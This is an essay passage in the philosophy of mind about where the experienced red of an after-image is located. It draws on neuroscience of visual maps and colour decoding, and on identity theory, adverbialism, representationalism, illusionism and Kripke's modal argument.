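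In 2020, Michael Beauchamp, Daniel Yoshor and colleagues got people to see whole forms. When they stimulated several electrodes at once, people did not see a coherent shape. So the researchers switched the current rapidly from one point on the map to the next, like tracing a letter on somebody's palm. Blind and sighted participants then recognised the letters and could draw them.

In these experiments, the activity was inside the skull, but the light appeared to be in front of the person, where there was nothing. The brain state therefore does not have the location that the person experiences. It does have a position relative to other activity on the map, and moving the current across the map moves the light in an orderly way. The match is between two sets of spatial relations, and since location is plausibly a structural property, it is hard to see why any further match would be needed.

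The map in V1 is only part of the explanation. Each point on it corresponds to a direction from the eye, which is why Brindley and Lewin's patient saw the spots move when her eyes moved. After-images also move with the eyes. To place the reddish patch on a particular part of the wall, the brain must combine its direction from the eye with information about the position of the eyes and head and the distance to the wall.

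The map is also active when people remember things. Woodry et al. (2026) showed people a series of objects at different places near the centre of gaze. When they later remembered an object, activity returned to the part of the map that represents the place where the object had first appeared, although nobody had asked them where it was. The more precise this reactivation was, the better they remembered.

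### Reading hue from brain activity

The visual cortex could match experienced colour abstractly, without itself turning red. *What is a representational map?* distinguishes a map laid out on the surface of the cortex, like the one in V1, from a map in which similar things evoke similar patterns of activity, wherever the cells are. For hue, we should look for the second kind of map.

In 2009, Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger showed people eight colours in a scanner and trained a computer program to tell from their brain activity which colour they were seeing. The program succeeded using activity from several visual areas and did best with V1. They also fitted a model in which each cell population responds most strongly to one hue, and used it to reconstruct colours they had left out of the fitting.

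Decoding a colour from brain activity doesn't show much by itself, because a researcher could decode it from the retina as well. But in V4, an area further along the visual pathway than V1, similar colours evoked similar patterns of activity, and the patterns formed a ring in the same order as the hue circle. The patterns in V1 did not, even though the decoding was better there. So information about hue is present early in the pathway, but the activity has the structure of experienced hue only later.

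There is also a little causal evidence. In 2008 Murphey, Yoshor and Beauchamp studied a patient who had an electrode over a colour-sensitive region on the underside of the brain. The site responded most strongly to bluish purple, and the patient saw that colour when the researchers passed current through it. The result comes from one site in one patient, but it is what we should expect if the activity does more than accompany the experience.

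### How good is the structural match?

To compare experience with the brain, researchers first need a measure of experience. Fleming and Shea (2024) describe the usual method. People judge how alike stimuli are, for instance by choosing which of two images is more like a third. Researchers use these judgments to give each pair of stimuli a number, then place the stimuli in a space so that the distances between them fit the numbers. These distances need not match any physical similarity among the stimuli.

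Pautz argues that the structure of experience often matches the physical world poorly, but he mostly means the world outside the brain. Blue looks more like purple than like green. Yet Pautz points out in *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?* that the way blue surfaces reflect light is no closer to purple than to green, and if anything is closer to green. In the brain's visual area V4, the neural pattern for blue is closer to the one for purple, which matches experience. Pautz (2016) calls these findings "bad external correlation" and "good internal correlation".

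Pautz's favourite case is smell. In *Representationalism About Consciousness* (2020), he compares citral and R-limonene, which both smell of citrus, with R-carvone, which smells minty. The resemblances among the molecules do not match those among the smells, but in a scanning study by James Howard and colleagues (2009), the resemblances among patterns of activity in the smell areas of the brain did. Similarly, the intensity of a pain rises in proportion to the firing rate of certain cells and depends very little on the size of the injury.

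Agreement on only three smells is weak evidence, because the closest of the three pairs would be the right one by chance one time in three. But Pautz cites similar results from other studies of smell and from studies of colour, and it would be strange if they were all luck.

The pattern is different for shape. Pautz notes that when the apparent length of a line doubles, the external length that the brain state normally indicates doubles too. The external match is therefore good, but the internal match is bad if we measure it in millimetres of V1, as the nine-to-one ratio between the two after-images shows. Some other feature of the activity might match better, since cells elsewhere could represent length without being laid out like a ruler. But Pautz extends his brain-based account from colour to shape mainly because a uniform theory would be simpler, and he accepts that the evidence for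 shape is weaker.

In *How to Achieve the Physicalist Dream*, however, Pautz (2020) follows the philosopher Robert Adams in questioning whether there is a systematic rule for working out, from any pattern of brain activity, the smell that goes with it. There may be no single correct way of arranging smells by similarity, and then there would be nothing definite for the rule to match. The good results above are compatible with this doubt, because a rough agreement in similarities is much less than a general rule.

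The best evidence against the doubt is that Brouwer and Heeger's model used a small rule of this kind to reconstruct colours it had not been fitted to. The rule covers only hue, which varies along a circle, whereas smells vary in many more ways and people describe them much less consistently. The rule may not be entirely stable either. When Brouwer and Heeger (2013) asked people to sort colours into categories, the patterns in V4 clustered by category, but they clustered less when people attended to something else. Either the experience changes with the task, or the match between the patterns and the experience is looser than it first appeared.

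### Why does space feel extended?

Integrated information theory tries to match experience with physical structure. Its founder, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, starts from what experience is like and works out what a physical system must be like to account for it. According to Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, the theory's central idea is that all quality is structure. They count the extendedness of space as a quality, and think it needs explaining as much as the blueness of the sky does.

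Andrew Haun and Tononi worked out the account of space in 2019. A person looking at a blank wall experiences an expanse made up of countless regions. Small regions lie inside larger ones, some regions overlap, and those that overlap or touch form bigger ones. On their view, the extended feel of space consists of these relations within experience.

The physical counterpart is a grid of cells with connections between neighbours, and the back of the cortex contains many such grids. Each group of cells makes some past and future states of the grid more likely than others. The sets of cells that the groups affect in this way overlap and contain one another just as the experienced regions do. The theory identifies the experience with the complete pattern of these causal relations, called a Φ-structure (pronounced "phi-structure").

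On this theory, an orderly map is therefore not enough for an experience of space. The sensor in a digital camera has a neater map of the scene than V1 does, but its light detectors hardly affect one another, so the theory implies that the sensor has no such experience. The theory also predicts that altering the connections in the grid should alter how space feels, even if every cell keeps firing exactly as before. Most neuroscientists would expect experience to change only if activity changes, so this prediction is a real test of the theory.

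The theory is very controversial, and tests of it have had mixed results so far. A 2025 study of 256 people by the Cogitate Consortium, a group that included both supporters and critics, did not find the sustained synchronised activity at the back of the brain that the theory predicts while a person goes on seeing something. That result is evidence about how an experience lasts, and only indirectly about why space feels extended.

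The theory may not help physical monism in any case, since its supporters regard experience as more fundamental than the physical description of it. A physical monist could accept the account of space without accepting that view, but the theory would help her less with colour. Hendren and colleagues say that introspection partly reveals the structure of experienced space, while red does not seem to have parts. They hope that studies of similarity will reveal structure that introspection misses.

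### What would a perfect match show?

If neuroscientists found a brain region whose activity matched experienced colour down to the smallest difference between two reds, they would have shown that the experience and the activity have the same structure. A table of numbers can also have that structure without being red. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that, given enough objects of any sort, one can always find some relations among them with whatever structure one likes. A match is therefore interesting only if the neural relations are important for some other reason, for example because they explain which colours the person confuses.

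Another problem is that a ring of patterns in V4 would not by itself show which pattern goes with red and which with green, because a perfect circle still fits itself after a half turn. Experienced colours are less symmetrical than a circle. The most vivid yellow, for instance, is much lighter than the most vivid blue. Genji Kawakita and colleagues (2025) used such irregularities to match colours between groups of people. They collected judgements of similarity among 93 colours, and a computer aligned the groups' results without information about which colour was which. It generally paired red with red and green with green for groups with typical colour vision, but it could not align their judgements with those of colour-blind people.

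So the structure of colour similarities may be asymmetrical enough to give each colour its own position. But Kawakita's group compared people with other people, not with brains, and Hendren and colleagues accept that such a match is necessary but not sufficient for two experiences to be the same. A person blind from birth could learn the whole table of similarities, including red's place in it, and it is natural to think she would still not know what red looks like.

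The red of the after-image also seems to fill a disc. Pautz uses this to argue against the idea that the red is a property of the brain state. If it is, then a property of scattered, non-round activity appears to be spread evenly over a round area, and a match between hues and patterns in V4 does not explain why. A physical monist might answer that the brain links the pattern for red to a place on the map, much as a printer's instructions link a colour code to a region of the page. That would explain how the person judges that a red disc is there. It would explain the red itself only if red is just a position in a structure, which integrated information theorists believe and most of their critics do not.

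## Is it a mistake to look for a red thing at all?

Looking for something red and round in the brain makes sense only if the after-image is a thing. Some philosophers think it isn't. On their view, anyone who asks where the red patch is has misunderstood what a person is doing when she says she sees one, though they disagree about what she is doing.

### A private cinema

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), Place blamed the puzzle on a mistake he called the phenomenological fallacy. It is the assumption that when someone describes how things look to her, she is describing the literal properties of objects on a kind of cinema screen inside her. If we make this assumption when a woman reports a green after-image, we conclude that something green has appeared inside her. We then have to explain where it is, since nothing in her brain is green.

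Place found the fallacy in the reasoning of the physiologist Charles Sherrington. Sherrington could trace the chain of causes from the sun to the eye and on to electrical disturbances in the cortex, but he found it inexplicable that the person then sees a flat, bright disc in the sky, with no hint that it is inside her head. He concluded that there must be two series of events, one physical and one psychical. Shape and distance troubled him more than colour did, but Place's answer applies equally well to them, since a person who describes a disc overhead is not describing the shape and position of something in an inner space.

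Place held that we first learn to describe the things around us, and only later use the same words to describe our experiences. The mistake is tempting because we recognise things by how they look, so it seems that we must describe the looks first and infer from them what the things are like. On Place's view, when the woman says that her after-image is green, she means that she is having the sort of experience she normally has when she looks at a green patch of light. Similarly, if a stationary light seems to her to move, a physiologist only has to show that the process in her brain is of the kind that normally occurs when a light does move, and doesn't need to find anything moving across an internal screen.

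J. R. Smythies objected that people could learn words for sense-data without first learning words for physical objects. Smart doubted this, because a teacher would need a public way to tell when a pupil had used a word wrongly. But even if Place was right about how we learn the words, that doesn't settle what the words describe. Children learn "fever" from hot foreheads, for example, but a fever is a condition of the whole body.

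Place's translation also leaves open in what respect the woman's experience is like the experience of seeing a green light. A critic will answer that green is present in both. Place would not have accepted this because, as Tartaglia stresses, he rejected phenomenal properties such as phenomenal red, in the sense of intrinsic features of conscious states that we know by introspection. However, explaining why people might mistakenly believe in such properties does not show that there are none. Place did show that "I have a green after-image" can be true when nothing is green, and that is enough to block the simplest argument against physical monism.

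### The after-image and the having of it

Smart considered the objection that an after-image is not in physical space but a brain process is, so they must be different things. He replied, as he did to the objection about the surgeon, that only the *experience of having* an after-image is a brain process. He added that in a sense there is no such thing as an after-image. We might compare an after-image to a limp. A man with a limp walks unevenly, but a surgeon who looked for the limp as a separate thing inside his leg would be confused.

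Smart thought that when people describe their experiences, they hold back from claiming that things are as they appear. A naive person might say that a patch of light on the wall is following her gaze. Once she learns not to trust such patches, she says that it looks *as though* there is a patch on the wall. Her words still describe a wall with a patch on it, but she no longer claims that the description is true. Smart read Ludwig Wittgenstein as holding the more radical view that she reports nothing and only expresses a temptation to say that there is a patch. Smart found this view attractive because it would leave no sensations for physics to explain, but he could not quite believe it. It seemed to him that a person who says "I have an after-image" is making a genuine report.

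If experiences are to be described in words for physical colours, the meaning of those words should not depend on the red of experience. Smart therefore explained "This is red" by the way people sort things. It means roughly that a normal observer would not easily pick the object out of a heap of geranium petals, but would pick it out of a heap of lettuce leaves. A colour-blind man can correctly say that something is red if he uses somebody else as his "colour meter". Smart counted this in favour of his account. His critics can reply that the account leaves something out, since the man knows which things are red but does not know how they look to other people.

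Shape and location are less of a problem for Smart than red. Geometry already defines "round" without referring to experience, so he doesn't have to. He also has no problem if the experience, being a brain process, turns out to have its own shape and location.

### Sensing redly

Smart says little about how an experience of several coloured shapes is structured. Adverbialists such as Roderick Chisholm and Wilfrid Sellars tried to describe experience without mentioning anything experienced, so they rewrote "She has a red after-image" as "She senses redly". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on representational theories, this approach was once so dominant among materialists that hardly anyone asked where the coloured thing was.

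In the 1970s, the philosopher Frank Jackson showed that the rewriting breaks down when an experience has several properties at once. Suppose that a woman has two after-images, a red square on the left and a green circle on the right. The adverbialist says that she senses redly, squarely, greenly and circularly. If we call her sensing e, we can write this as:

Redly(e) & Squarely(e) & Greenly(e) & Circularly(e)

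Now suppose that the square is green and the circle is red. This is a different experience, but she still senses redly, squarely, greenly and circularly. The order of the adverbs makes no difference, so the adverbialist has given both experiences the same description. Someone who believes in sense-data can distinguish the two by saying that one thing is red and square and another is green and circular. Jackson, who believed in sense-data at the time, called the adverbialist's difficulty the many-property problem.

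An adverbialist might join the adverbs and say that the woman senses red-squarely and green-circularly. But if "red-squarely" is a single, indivisible word, the "red" in it has no meaning of its own, like the "cat" in "catastrophe", so it no longer follows that she senses redly. Yet anyone who has a red, square after-image obviously has a red one. The adverbialist would also need a new, unrelated word for every combination of colour and shape.

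It is more promising to say that she has two sensings, e and f:

Redly(e) & Squarely(e) & Greenly(f) & Circularly(f)

This separates the two cases and keeps the inference to "She senses redly". But the natural reason to say there are two sensings is that there are two patches, and the adverbialist has just denied that there are any. The patches are also side by side, and the sensings are not side by side in the same way. If anything, the brain activity for the left-hand patch is on the right. We could add that e occurs "leftly" and f "rightly", which is tolerable for two patches but very strained for a complex pattern such as a tartan.

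Michael Tye proposed in 1984 that an operator ties "redly" to "squarely", with rules that let us infer each adverb separately. The logic works, but the obvious way to explain the operator is to say that it is for the perceiver as if one thing were both red and square, and this describes a scene that her experience presents. Tye later became a leading representationalist. Justin D'Ambrosio (2019) lets the whole phrase "a red square" modify the verb and treats perceiving as an activity that can succeed or fail. We understand such activities well enough. A man can hunt a white stag and a brown bear in a forest that contains neither, without thereby hunting a brown stag and a white bear.

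D'Ambrosio's version probably solves Jackson's problem. It assigns the activity success conditions that have the structure of a scene, with colours attached to shapes. A physical monist then has to explain how a brain attaches them. This is a real task for the brain, which sometimes gets it wrong. When the psychologists Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt (1982) flashed coloured letters at people, some reported seeing a letter in the colour of its neighbour.

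### What the experience represents

Representationalists start from the scene. Their account of the reddish patch goes like this:

1. An experience represents the world as being a certain way, so it can be accurate or inaccurate.
2. When someone sees a ripe tomato in good light, her experience is accurate. The red she is aware of is the tomato's colour and not a feature of her experience.
3. If she hallucinates a tomato that looks just the same, her experience represents the same sort of thing, a red tomato in front of her. There is no tomato, so the experience is inaccurate.
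4. The after-image is also inaccurate. It represents a reddish disc at a certain place on the wall, where there is no disc.
5. The red, the roundness and the place therefore belong to what the experience represents. The experience itself has the different property of *representing* something red, round and on the wall.

A representation need not have the properties it represents. A false report of a fire in Leeds, for example, is neither hot nor in Leeds. The Stanford entry applies this principle to Bertie's green after-image and concludes that believers in sense-data, Bertrand Russell in particular, "mistook a nonactual material thing for an actual immaterial thing."

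The many-property problem disappears. The woman's experience represents that there is an x and a y such that:

Red(x) & Square(x) & Green(y) & Circular(y) & LeftOf(x, y)

The formula specifies only how things are *represented* as being, so it can describe her experience even if there is no x and no y. Swapping the colours gives a different formula.

Representationalism also explains why an after-image looks larger on a more distant wall. The adapted patch of retina always covers the same angle, and the disc that would fill that angle gets wider with distance:

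width = 2 × distance × tan(angle / 2)

An after-image two degrees wide matches a disc 3.5 centimetres across on a wall one metre away, and one 10.5 centimetres across on a wall three metres away. If the after-image were an inner object, we would have to explain why it grows when the viewer looks from the near wall to the far one. But we should expect this growth if the after-image is a matter of what the brain represents, because the visual system works out size from angle and distance.

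The best-known argument for the view comes from Gilbert Harman (1990), who asked his readers to look at a tree and try to attend to features of their own experience. He predicted that they would find only features of the tree, including its position relative to them. Critics reply with counterexamples such as blurred vision. When a short-sighted man takes off his glasses, he does not think the tree has become fuzzy, and he seems to notice something about his seeing. A representationalist can say that his experience now represents the location of the tree's edges less precisely. That seems right about the edges, but it may not capture everything he notices.

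After-images may be a counterexample to representationalism. Paul Boghossian and David Velleman argued in 1989 that a person having one needn't be under any illusion that something red is in front of her. She isn't deceived, but the lines in a familiar illusion still look unequal to people who have measured them, so an experience can represent what the person having it knows to be false. A harder case is an after-image seen with the eyes shut, which seems to be in no particular place. Here representationalists have an advantage over anyone who believes in a red object, because a representation can leave the location unspecified, just as "He lives somewhere in Leeds" doesn't give the man's address even though he has a definite one.

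### How can a colour that nothing has be so vivid?

The philosopher Brian Loar asked us to compare seeing a lemon with hallucinating one exactly like it. We want to say that the two lemons look alike, but the hallucinated lemon does not exist, and something that does not exist cannot resemble a real lemon. The Stanford entry answers that everyone has to make sense of talk about things that do not exist, since even people with no interest in the mind want to say that Pegasus had wings. This reply is fair but incomplete, because people are struck by an after-image in a way that they are not struck by the whiteness of Pegasus.

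Some representationalists drop the non-existent objects and say that a hallucination makes a person aware only of properties. In an example from Adam Pautz, someone who has never come across the relevant colours or shapes hallucinates a red ellipse, an orange circle and a green square. She can now form beliefs she could not have formed before, such as that red is more like orange than like green. If she has learned this from her hallucination, red must have been available to her in some way, even though nothing in front of her was red.

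Tomatoes and pillar boxes really do have colours like that of the reddish patch, so we might say that the brain is only putting a real property in the wrong place. But Paul Churchland (2005) described after-images with colours that no surface could have. Someone who stares at a yellow disc and then looks at something black may see a blue that seems as dark as black and still distinctly blue. The representationalist can reply that the brain represents two common properties, hue and darkness, in a combination that never occurs, as we do when we imagine a centaur.

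None of this accounts for vividness, because the word "red", a semaphore signal and *rouge* on a blackboard all represent red, yet none gives anyone an experience. For this reason no one holds that representing a colour is enough by itself. Fred Dretske required the representation to be a sensory one that is part of how the visual system is built to work. Tye required it to be independent of the person's concepts and "poised", which means roughly that it is available to affect what she believes and wants. William Lycan appealed to its causal role in general.

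These conditions separate vision from semaphore. They may still be too broad, since a daydreaming driver can brake at a red light without being aware of it. Most representationalists accept that his visual system represented the red, and say that awareness requires something further, such as attention or a higher-order state about that representation. But the person looking at the wall *is* aware of the red, and this awareness seemed so hard to find in a description of neurons. Representationalists have a good answer to where the red thing is, but they need a separate theory of awareness to explain why the red seems present to her.

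### What makes a brain state represent red?

A physical monist also has to explain representation. The usual account begins with indication. Smoke indicates fire, and in the same sense a brain state that normally occurs when something red is in view indicates red. Indication alone leaves no room for error, so Dretske and Tye added a standard of correct working. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" still has the function of indicating how much petrol is in the tank. Likewise, after someone stares at the green disc, her eyes send the signal whose function is to indicate a pinkish surface, so the signal represents such a surface even though the wall is white.

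This account works best if red is a physical property of surfaces, as Byrne and Hilbert think. Someone who believes that no surface has the red we see can still be a representationalist, but he can't explain the representation of red in this way, because there would never have been anything red for experience to indicate. A representationalist also can't define red as a surface's power to cause red experiences if he defines a red experience as one that represents red, since each definition would depend on the other. Smart's example of sorting geranium petals from lettuce would avoid this circularity, because we can describe how people sort them without mentioning how red looks.

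If red is a type of reflectance, however, representationalists have to explain why the similarities we see among colours poorly match the similarities among reflectances. They can say that the brain represents reflectances in its own format, which makes some of them seem more alike than they are. But then part of what the experience is like comes from the format, and representationalists had hoped to explain all of it by what the experience represents.

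Another difficulty is whether what a brain state represents depends on its history. Ned Block (1990) imagined a planet where everything has the opposite of its colour on Earth, so that the sky is yellow. A traveller arrives there with lenses in his eyes that reverse the colours again, and notices no difference. After enough years, yellow regularly causes the brain state he has when he looks at the sky. If what that state represents depends on its current causes, it now represents yellow, yet the sky surely looks to him as it always did. On Dretske's account, the state gets its function from evolution, so it still represents blue. But this account implies that an exact physical copy of the traveller, assembled by chance a moment ago, would have no colour experience at all.

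Both accounts imply that two people could have identical brains and different experiences. This is compatible with physical monism, because causes and evolutionary histories are physical, but not with the claim that the experience is just the brain state. To keep the experience inside the head, Sydney Shoemaker proposed that it represents a surface's disposition to cause experiences of that same type. Joseph Levine points out that this is circular, because the experience and the property are each explained in terms of the other. Levine doesn't think the circle is vicious, but it means Shoemaker has not reduced red to anything more basic.

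Roundness and location are much easier to explain than red. A state whose function is to indicate round things on the left represents something we can define without mentioning experience, and few people suspect that geometry leaves out what roundness is really like.

### Does a map of a green field have to be green?

Representationalists and identity theorists both rely on the principle that a representation need not have the properties it represents. For example, the word "red" is usually printed in black. Daniel Dennett extended the point from colour and shape to time. Someone who is told "Tom arrived after Bill" hears about Tom first but learns that Bill arrived first.

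The LessWrong commenter bryjnar relied on this principle when objecting that Porter confused being green with experiencing something green. Another commenter, lavalamp, suggested that Porter was insisting on finding colours in the territory when they belonged only to the map. Porter answered that the map is part of the territory. If conscious experience is the map, and everything real is physical, then the experience is physical too, so assigning the colours to it does not remove them from the physical world.

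Porter's opponents agree that external objects are not green in the relevant sense, and they place the green in experience, as if experience were a separate space with its own contents. Porter thought they had forgotten that, on their own view, experience is made of the same colourless atoms as everything else. This is a good point against anyone who says that the green is literally *in* the experience, as some people do.

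It is not a good point against representationalists. "On the map" can mean that the map has a certain property, such as being printed in green ink, or that the map represents something as having it. The map is part of the territory, so its ink is too. But if a field is only labelled "green" in black letters, the map can be real without any part of it being green. Porter needs a reason to think that experience resembles the coloured map and not the labelled one. His reason was that we can attend to our experience and find the colour there. But Harman asked his readers to do the same and expected them to find only the colour of the tree.

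### Dennett and the pink ring

Dennett went further than the representationalists. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991) he discussed a grid of partly coloured lines in which people see a faint pinkish ring spreading across the white paper, although the paper between the lines has no pink on it. Dennett thought the brain need not fill the ring in with some sort of mental paint, as many people suppose. It need only label a region as pink, much as a colour-by-numbers picture labels its regions before anyone colours them. He saw no reason for the brain to produce any pink as well, because nobody is inside to look at the result. The brain can also specify the region's shape without drawing it.

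Dennett's imaginary opponent Otto protests that the pink ring certainly *seems* to be there. In the passage that Porter discussed in the comments on *Consciousness*, Dennett replied that Otto appears to be referring to "a private shade of homogeneous pink" but is really picking out only a complex of dispositions in his brain. These include dispositions to call the ring pink, to match it with certain paint samples, and to be reminded of other pink things.

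Keith Frankish later named this kind of view illusionism. A representationalist thinks that the experience misrepresents the wall as having a reddish patch. An illusionist adds that, when the person reflects on her experience, she misrepresents the experience itself as containing a simple, private red. On this view, she does have experiences and can tell red from green as well as anyone, but her experiences lack the special quality that she takes herself to be acquainted with.

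The usual objection is that an illusion of red is already everything we wanted to explain. A wall can seem red without being red, but if red seems present to a person, then surely it is present, because here the seeming is the thing itself. Chrisley and Sloman (2016) quote a passage in which the philosopher John Searle represents the view that the subjective state exists by definition and cannot be explained away. Porter said much the same to Dennett, allowing that people can be mistaken about how things appear to them, "but not as mistaken as you would have us believe."

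The objection is not conclusive, because "it seems to her that red is present" has two readings. It may mean that she is strongly inclined to take red to be present, which illusionists accept. Or it may mean that a red appearance is there for her to notice, which they deny. The second does not follow from the first. People are also not very reliable about appearances. One of Porter's readers owned a blue mug and a purple mug that he could not tell apart from the corner of his eye. A mug might look blue until he turned towards it, then seem both blue and purple for a moment before looking definitely purple. Another reader compared the black of a painting, a coffee cup, a telephone and his closed eyes, and could find no single feeling of black that they shared. It is hard to say exactly which coloured items were present in these cases, and easier to say what the readers were inclined to judge.

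However, these are mistakes about details, whereas illusionists claim that people are wrong about whether there is any such quality at all. The person at the wall also firmly judges that the wall is white, yet the patch still looks reddish. Dennett has to describe this as an inclination that she overrules, rather like the temptation in Smart's account of Wittgenstein. To many people that sounds like a nagging hunch, which is nothing like the reddish patch.

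The illusionist's best hope is to explain why a brain would produce such a conviction. Gary Drescher compared the qualities of experience to the symbols that some programming languages generate as arbitrary tags. A program can tell whether two tags are the same, but it has no access to what makes each tag the one it is. If the brain labelled colours in a similar way, a person could tell red from green at once without being able to say how they differ, and she might well conclude that red is simple and indescribable. Porter objected that we would still have to explain how the symbol gives rise to the colour, but an illusionist has to explain only why she is so sure that the colour exists. Drescher's comparison explains part of that. It is less helpful in explaining why the patch seems *red*, rather than just different from green in some way she can't describe. For that, the illusionist has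 to fall back on the dispositions, including all the similarities between red and other colours.

Almost nobody raises the same objection about shape or location, and an illusionist can reasonably ask why colour should be different. The critic answers that we know what it would take for the patch to be round and on the wall, and that this is exactly what the experience seems to show us. But a physicist would describe the patch's redness as a way of reflecting light, and many people cannot recognise the colour they saw in that description.

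## Can an experience be identical with a brain state that seems so unlike it?

If an after-image is not a thing, nobody has to find anything red in the brain. But the person at the wall still has an experience, and it feels different from an experience of green. Identity theorists say that her experience is a brain state in the strict sense that Cicero is Tully, one man with two names. Smart refused to say that experiences are merely correlated with brain processes, because correlation requires two separate things, such as footprints and a burglar.

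### Lightning and electricity

Smart's main comparison was with lightning. People talked about lightning for thousands of years before physicists discovered that it is an electrical discharge. The flash in the sky is the discharge itself, rather than a separate event that regularly accompanies it.

"Lightning" and "electrical discharge" have different meanings, so nobody could have discovered that lightning is an electrical discharge from the meanings of the words alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the identity theory, we can tell by looking that something is lightning, but we need theory and experiment to tell that it consists of moving charges. Place gave the example of a table that is also an old packing case. The two descriptions differ in meaning but apply to the same piece of furniture. In the same way, "experience of a reddish patch" and "brain process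 X" could differ in meaning but refer to the same event.

Smart used the comparison to answer two further objections. The first was that today's physiology might turn out to be as wrong as the ancient theory that connected the mind with the heart. It might, but physicists could also be wrong about lightning, and that possibility is no reason to think they are. The second was that a man can imagine turning to stone and still having after-images. Smart replied that he could also imagine lightning being a purely optical phenomenon, though it isn't one.

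None of this is evidence that the identity holds. Smart admitted that no experiment could decide between his theory and epiphenomenalism. He compared the dualist to Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who held that God created the earth about six thousand years ago with the fossils already in the rocks. Nothing can refute Gosse's view, but it leaves millions of facts about the fossils unexplained, and Smart thought dualism left the laws linking brains to experiences unexplained in the same way. The comparison makes the identity theory look a little stronger than it is. Geologists can explain why a pterodactyl's bones are as they are, but Smart conceded that nobody yet knew what distinguishes the brain processes that are experiences from those that aren't.

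### Where does an experience happen?

Place also used the example of a cloud, which is a mass of water droplets. Malcolm (1964), in *Scientific Materialism and the Identity Theory*, suggested that Place would not have counted this as an identity without assuming that the cloud and the droplets are in the same region at the same time. A brain process is in a region inside the skull. The philosopher Jerome Shaffer argued that it makes no sense to say this of a mental event. Richard Lee (2004), in *Shaffer's Spatial Argument*, lays out the reasoning. If mental events were physical events in the body, they would occur at some point in the body. They don't, because any statement that they occurred here or there would be senseless. So they are not physical events in the body. (The apparent place of the reddish patch doesn't come into this. The issue is where the person's *having* the experience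 takes place.)

Smart thought we could add a convention that gives a sense to statements about where a thought is, and Shaffer himself had proposed one. If thoughts turned out to correspond one to one with brain processes, we could stipulate that a thought is wherever its brain process is. Malcolm admired the ingenuity of this proposal but thought the new statements would only be shorthand for statements about where the brain process is.

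Malcolm is right if the thought and the process are two things. But if they are one thing, saying where the process is already says where the thought is, so there is nothing to abbreviate. A convention therefore can't establish the identity. It doesn't have to, because Shaffer objected that statements about where a thought is make no sense, and a convention would give them a meaning.

Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, called the principle that experiences have no location a metaphysical prejudice. He added that we may think of location as belonging primarily to objects, and only derivatively to what happens in them. But then the firing of a nerve also has a location only derivatively, so it doesn't differ from an experience in this respect. Ordinary speech seems to support Lewis, since we can say that a woman had her after-image in the kitchen and not in the garden,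 and physiologists would just locate the experience more precisely.

### "Something is going on"

Max Black's objection is much harder to answer. To discover that A is B, people must first pick out A and B in different ways. Astronomers picked out Venus by two different properties, being a bright object in the evening sky and being a bright object in the morning sky. Suppose the woman at the wall learns that her experience is brain process X. Physiologists pick out process X by its electrical and chemical properties, but she picks out her experience by what it is like, which seems to be a further, mental property of the same event. So even if there is only one event, it appears to have both physical and non-physical properties.

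Smart replied with an analysis like Place's, but without the word "experience". "I see an orange after-image" means roughly that something is going on in the speaker which is like what goes on when she is awake, her eyes are open and there is a well-lit orange in front of her. The phrase "something is going on which is like" is topic-neutral, a term Smart adapted from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, because it leaves open whether what is going on is physical. Similarly, a person who has never heard of doctors can truly say "Someone is in the room" when the doctor is there, and that someone is the doctor, not a second person. So the speaker can report a brain process without mentioning any mental property of it, by saying only that it resembles another process.

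Smart still has to say in what respect the two processes are alike. The retina of a patient under anaesthetic can respond to orange light much as it does when she is awake. Something is then going on in her that is like what goes on when she sees an orange, yet she sees nothing. David Chalmers, whom the Stanford entry quotes, objected on these lines that "something is going on" covers too much if we read it broadly, and doesn't help to show that experiences are physical if we read it as covering only experiences. Smart answered that the process must be one that *typically* goes on in those circumstances. But the retina's response typically goes on then too, so he needs a more specific resemblance. The obvious one is that the two processes are alike in how things look to the person, which is the property he was trying to leave out.

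Lewis held that an experience is, by definition, whatever state has certain typical causes and effects. He compared this to the unlocked state of a combination lock on a bicycle chain. "Unlocked" means the state that results from setting the right numbers and allows the lock to open when someone pulls it. If we take the lock apart, we find that the state with those causes and effects is the alignment of some slotted discs. So, at least in locks of that kind, being unlocked is the alignment of the discs, and we don't need to appeal to simplicity to prove it. In the same way, if neural states have the causes and effects that define experiences, they are the experiences.

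The argument depends on whether causes and effects define an experience. If they do, epiphenomenalism contradicts itself, since it says that experiences have no physical effects. Lewis accepted this consequence. Papineau, in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, thinks epiphenomenalism is false but finds no contradiction in it, and concludes that we must have some way of thinking about experiences that doesn't mention what they do. That seems right, because the woman can, without misusing words, wonder whether the reddish look of the patch has any effect at all.

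Block makes Black's objection more exact by listing what the property by which she picks out her experience could be. Call it M.

- If M is mental, the physical monist has to say what M is, and is no better off than before.
- If M is physical, then "M is brain property such-and-such" is another discovery, which seems to require another pair of properties, and so on without end.
- If M is non-physical, physical monism is false.
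- If M is topic-neutral, the theory seems to have explained the felt character away.
- If there is no M, she thinks about her experience directly and not by way of some property of it.

Block defends a combination of the mental, physical and direct options. Many recent identity theorists rely on some version of direct thinking, partly because it may also help them respond to an argument by Saul Kripke.

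### Why pain is not like heat

Smart's generation thought scientific identities were contingent, meaning they are true but might have been false. Scott Soames's *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015) credits Kripke with showing that this was a mistake even about heat and water. If heat is the motion of molecules, they are one thing, and it could not have failed to be itself. Scientists had to discover the identity, but that does not mean it could have been false.

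Still, it *seems* that heat might have been something else. Kripke's explanation is that we imagine a possible world in which molecules move just as fast but nobody feels warm, perhaps because the creatures there have different nerves. We then carelessly describe it as a world without heat, when it actually contains heat that nobody feels as heat.

Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, considered the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre that philosophers use as a stand-in for whatever the right brain state turns out to be. A set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) gives his argument in steps, which come to this:

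1. We can clearly conceive of pain without C-fibres firing, or of C-fibres firing without pain.
2. So it is possible for one to occur without the other.
3. If pain were the firing of C-fibres, this would not be possible.
4. So pain is not the firing of C-fibres.

The identity theorist cannot treat the first step as Kripke treated heat, by saying that we are really imagining C-fibres that fire without anyone feeling it as pain, because if nobody feels pain, there is no pain. Likewise, if brain process X occurred but nothing looked reddish to anyone, there would be no experience of the reddish patch. Surface colour, however, is like heat in this respect, because a tomato could reflect light exactly as it does now even if it looked red to nobody.

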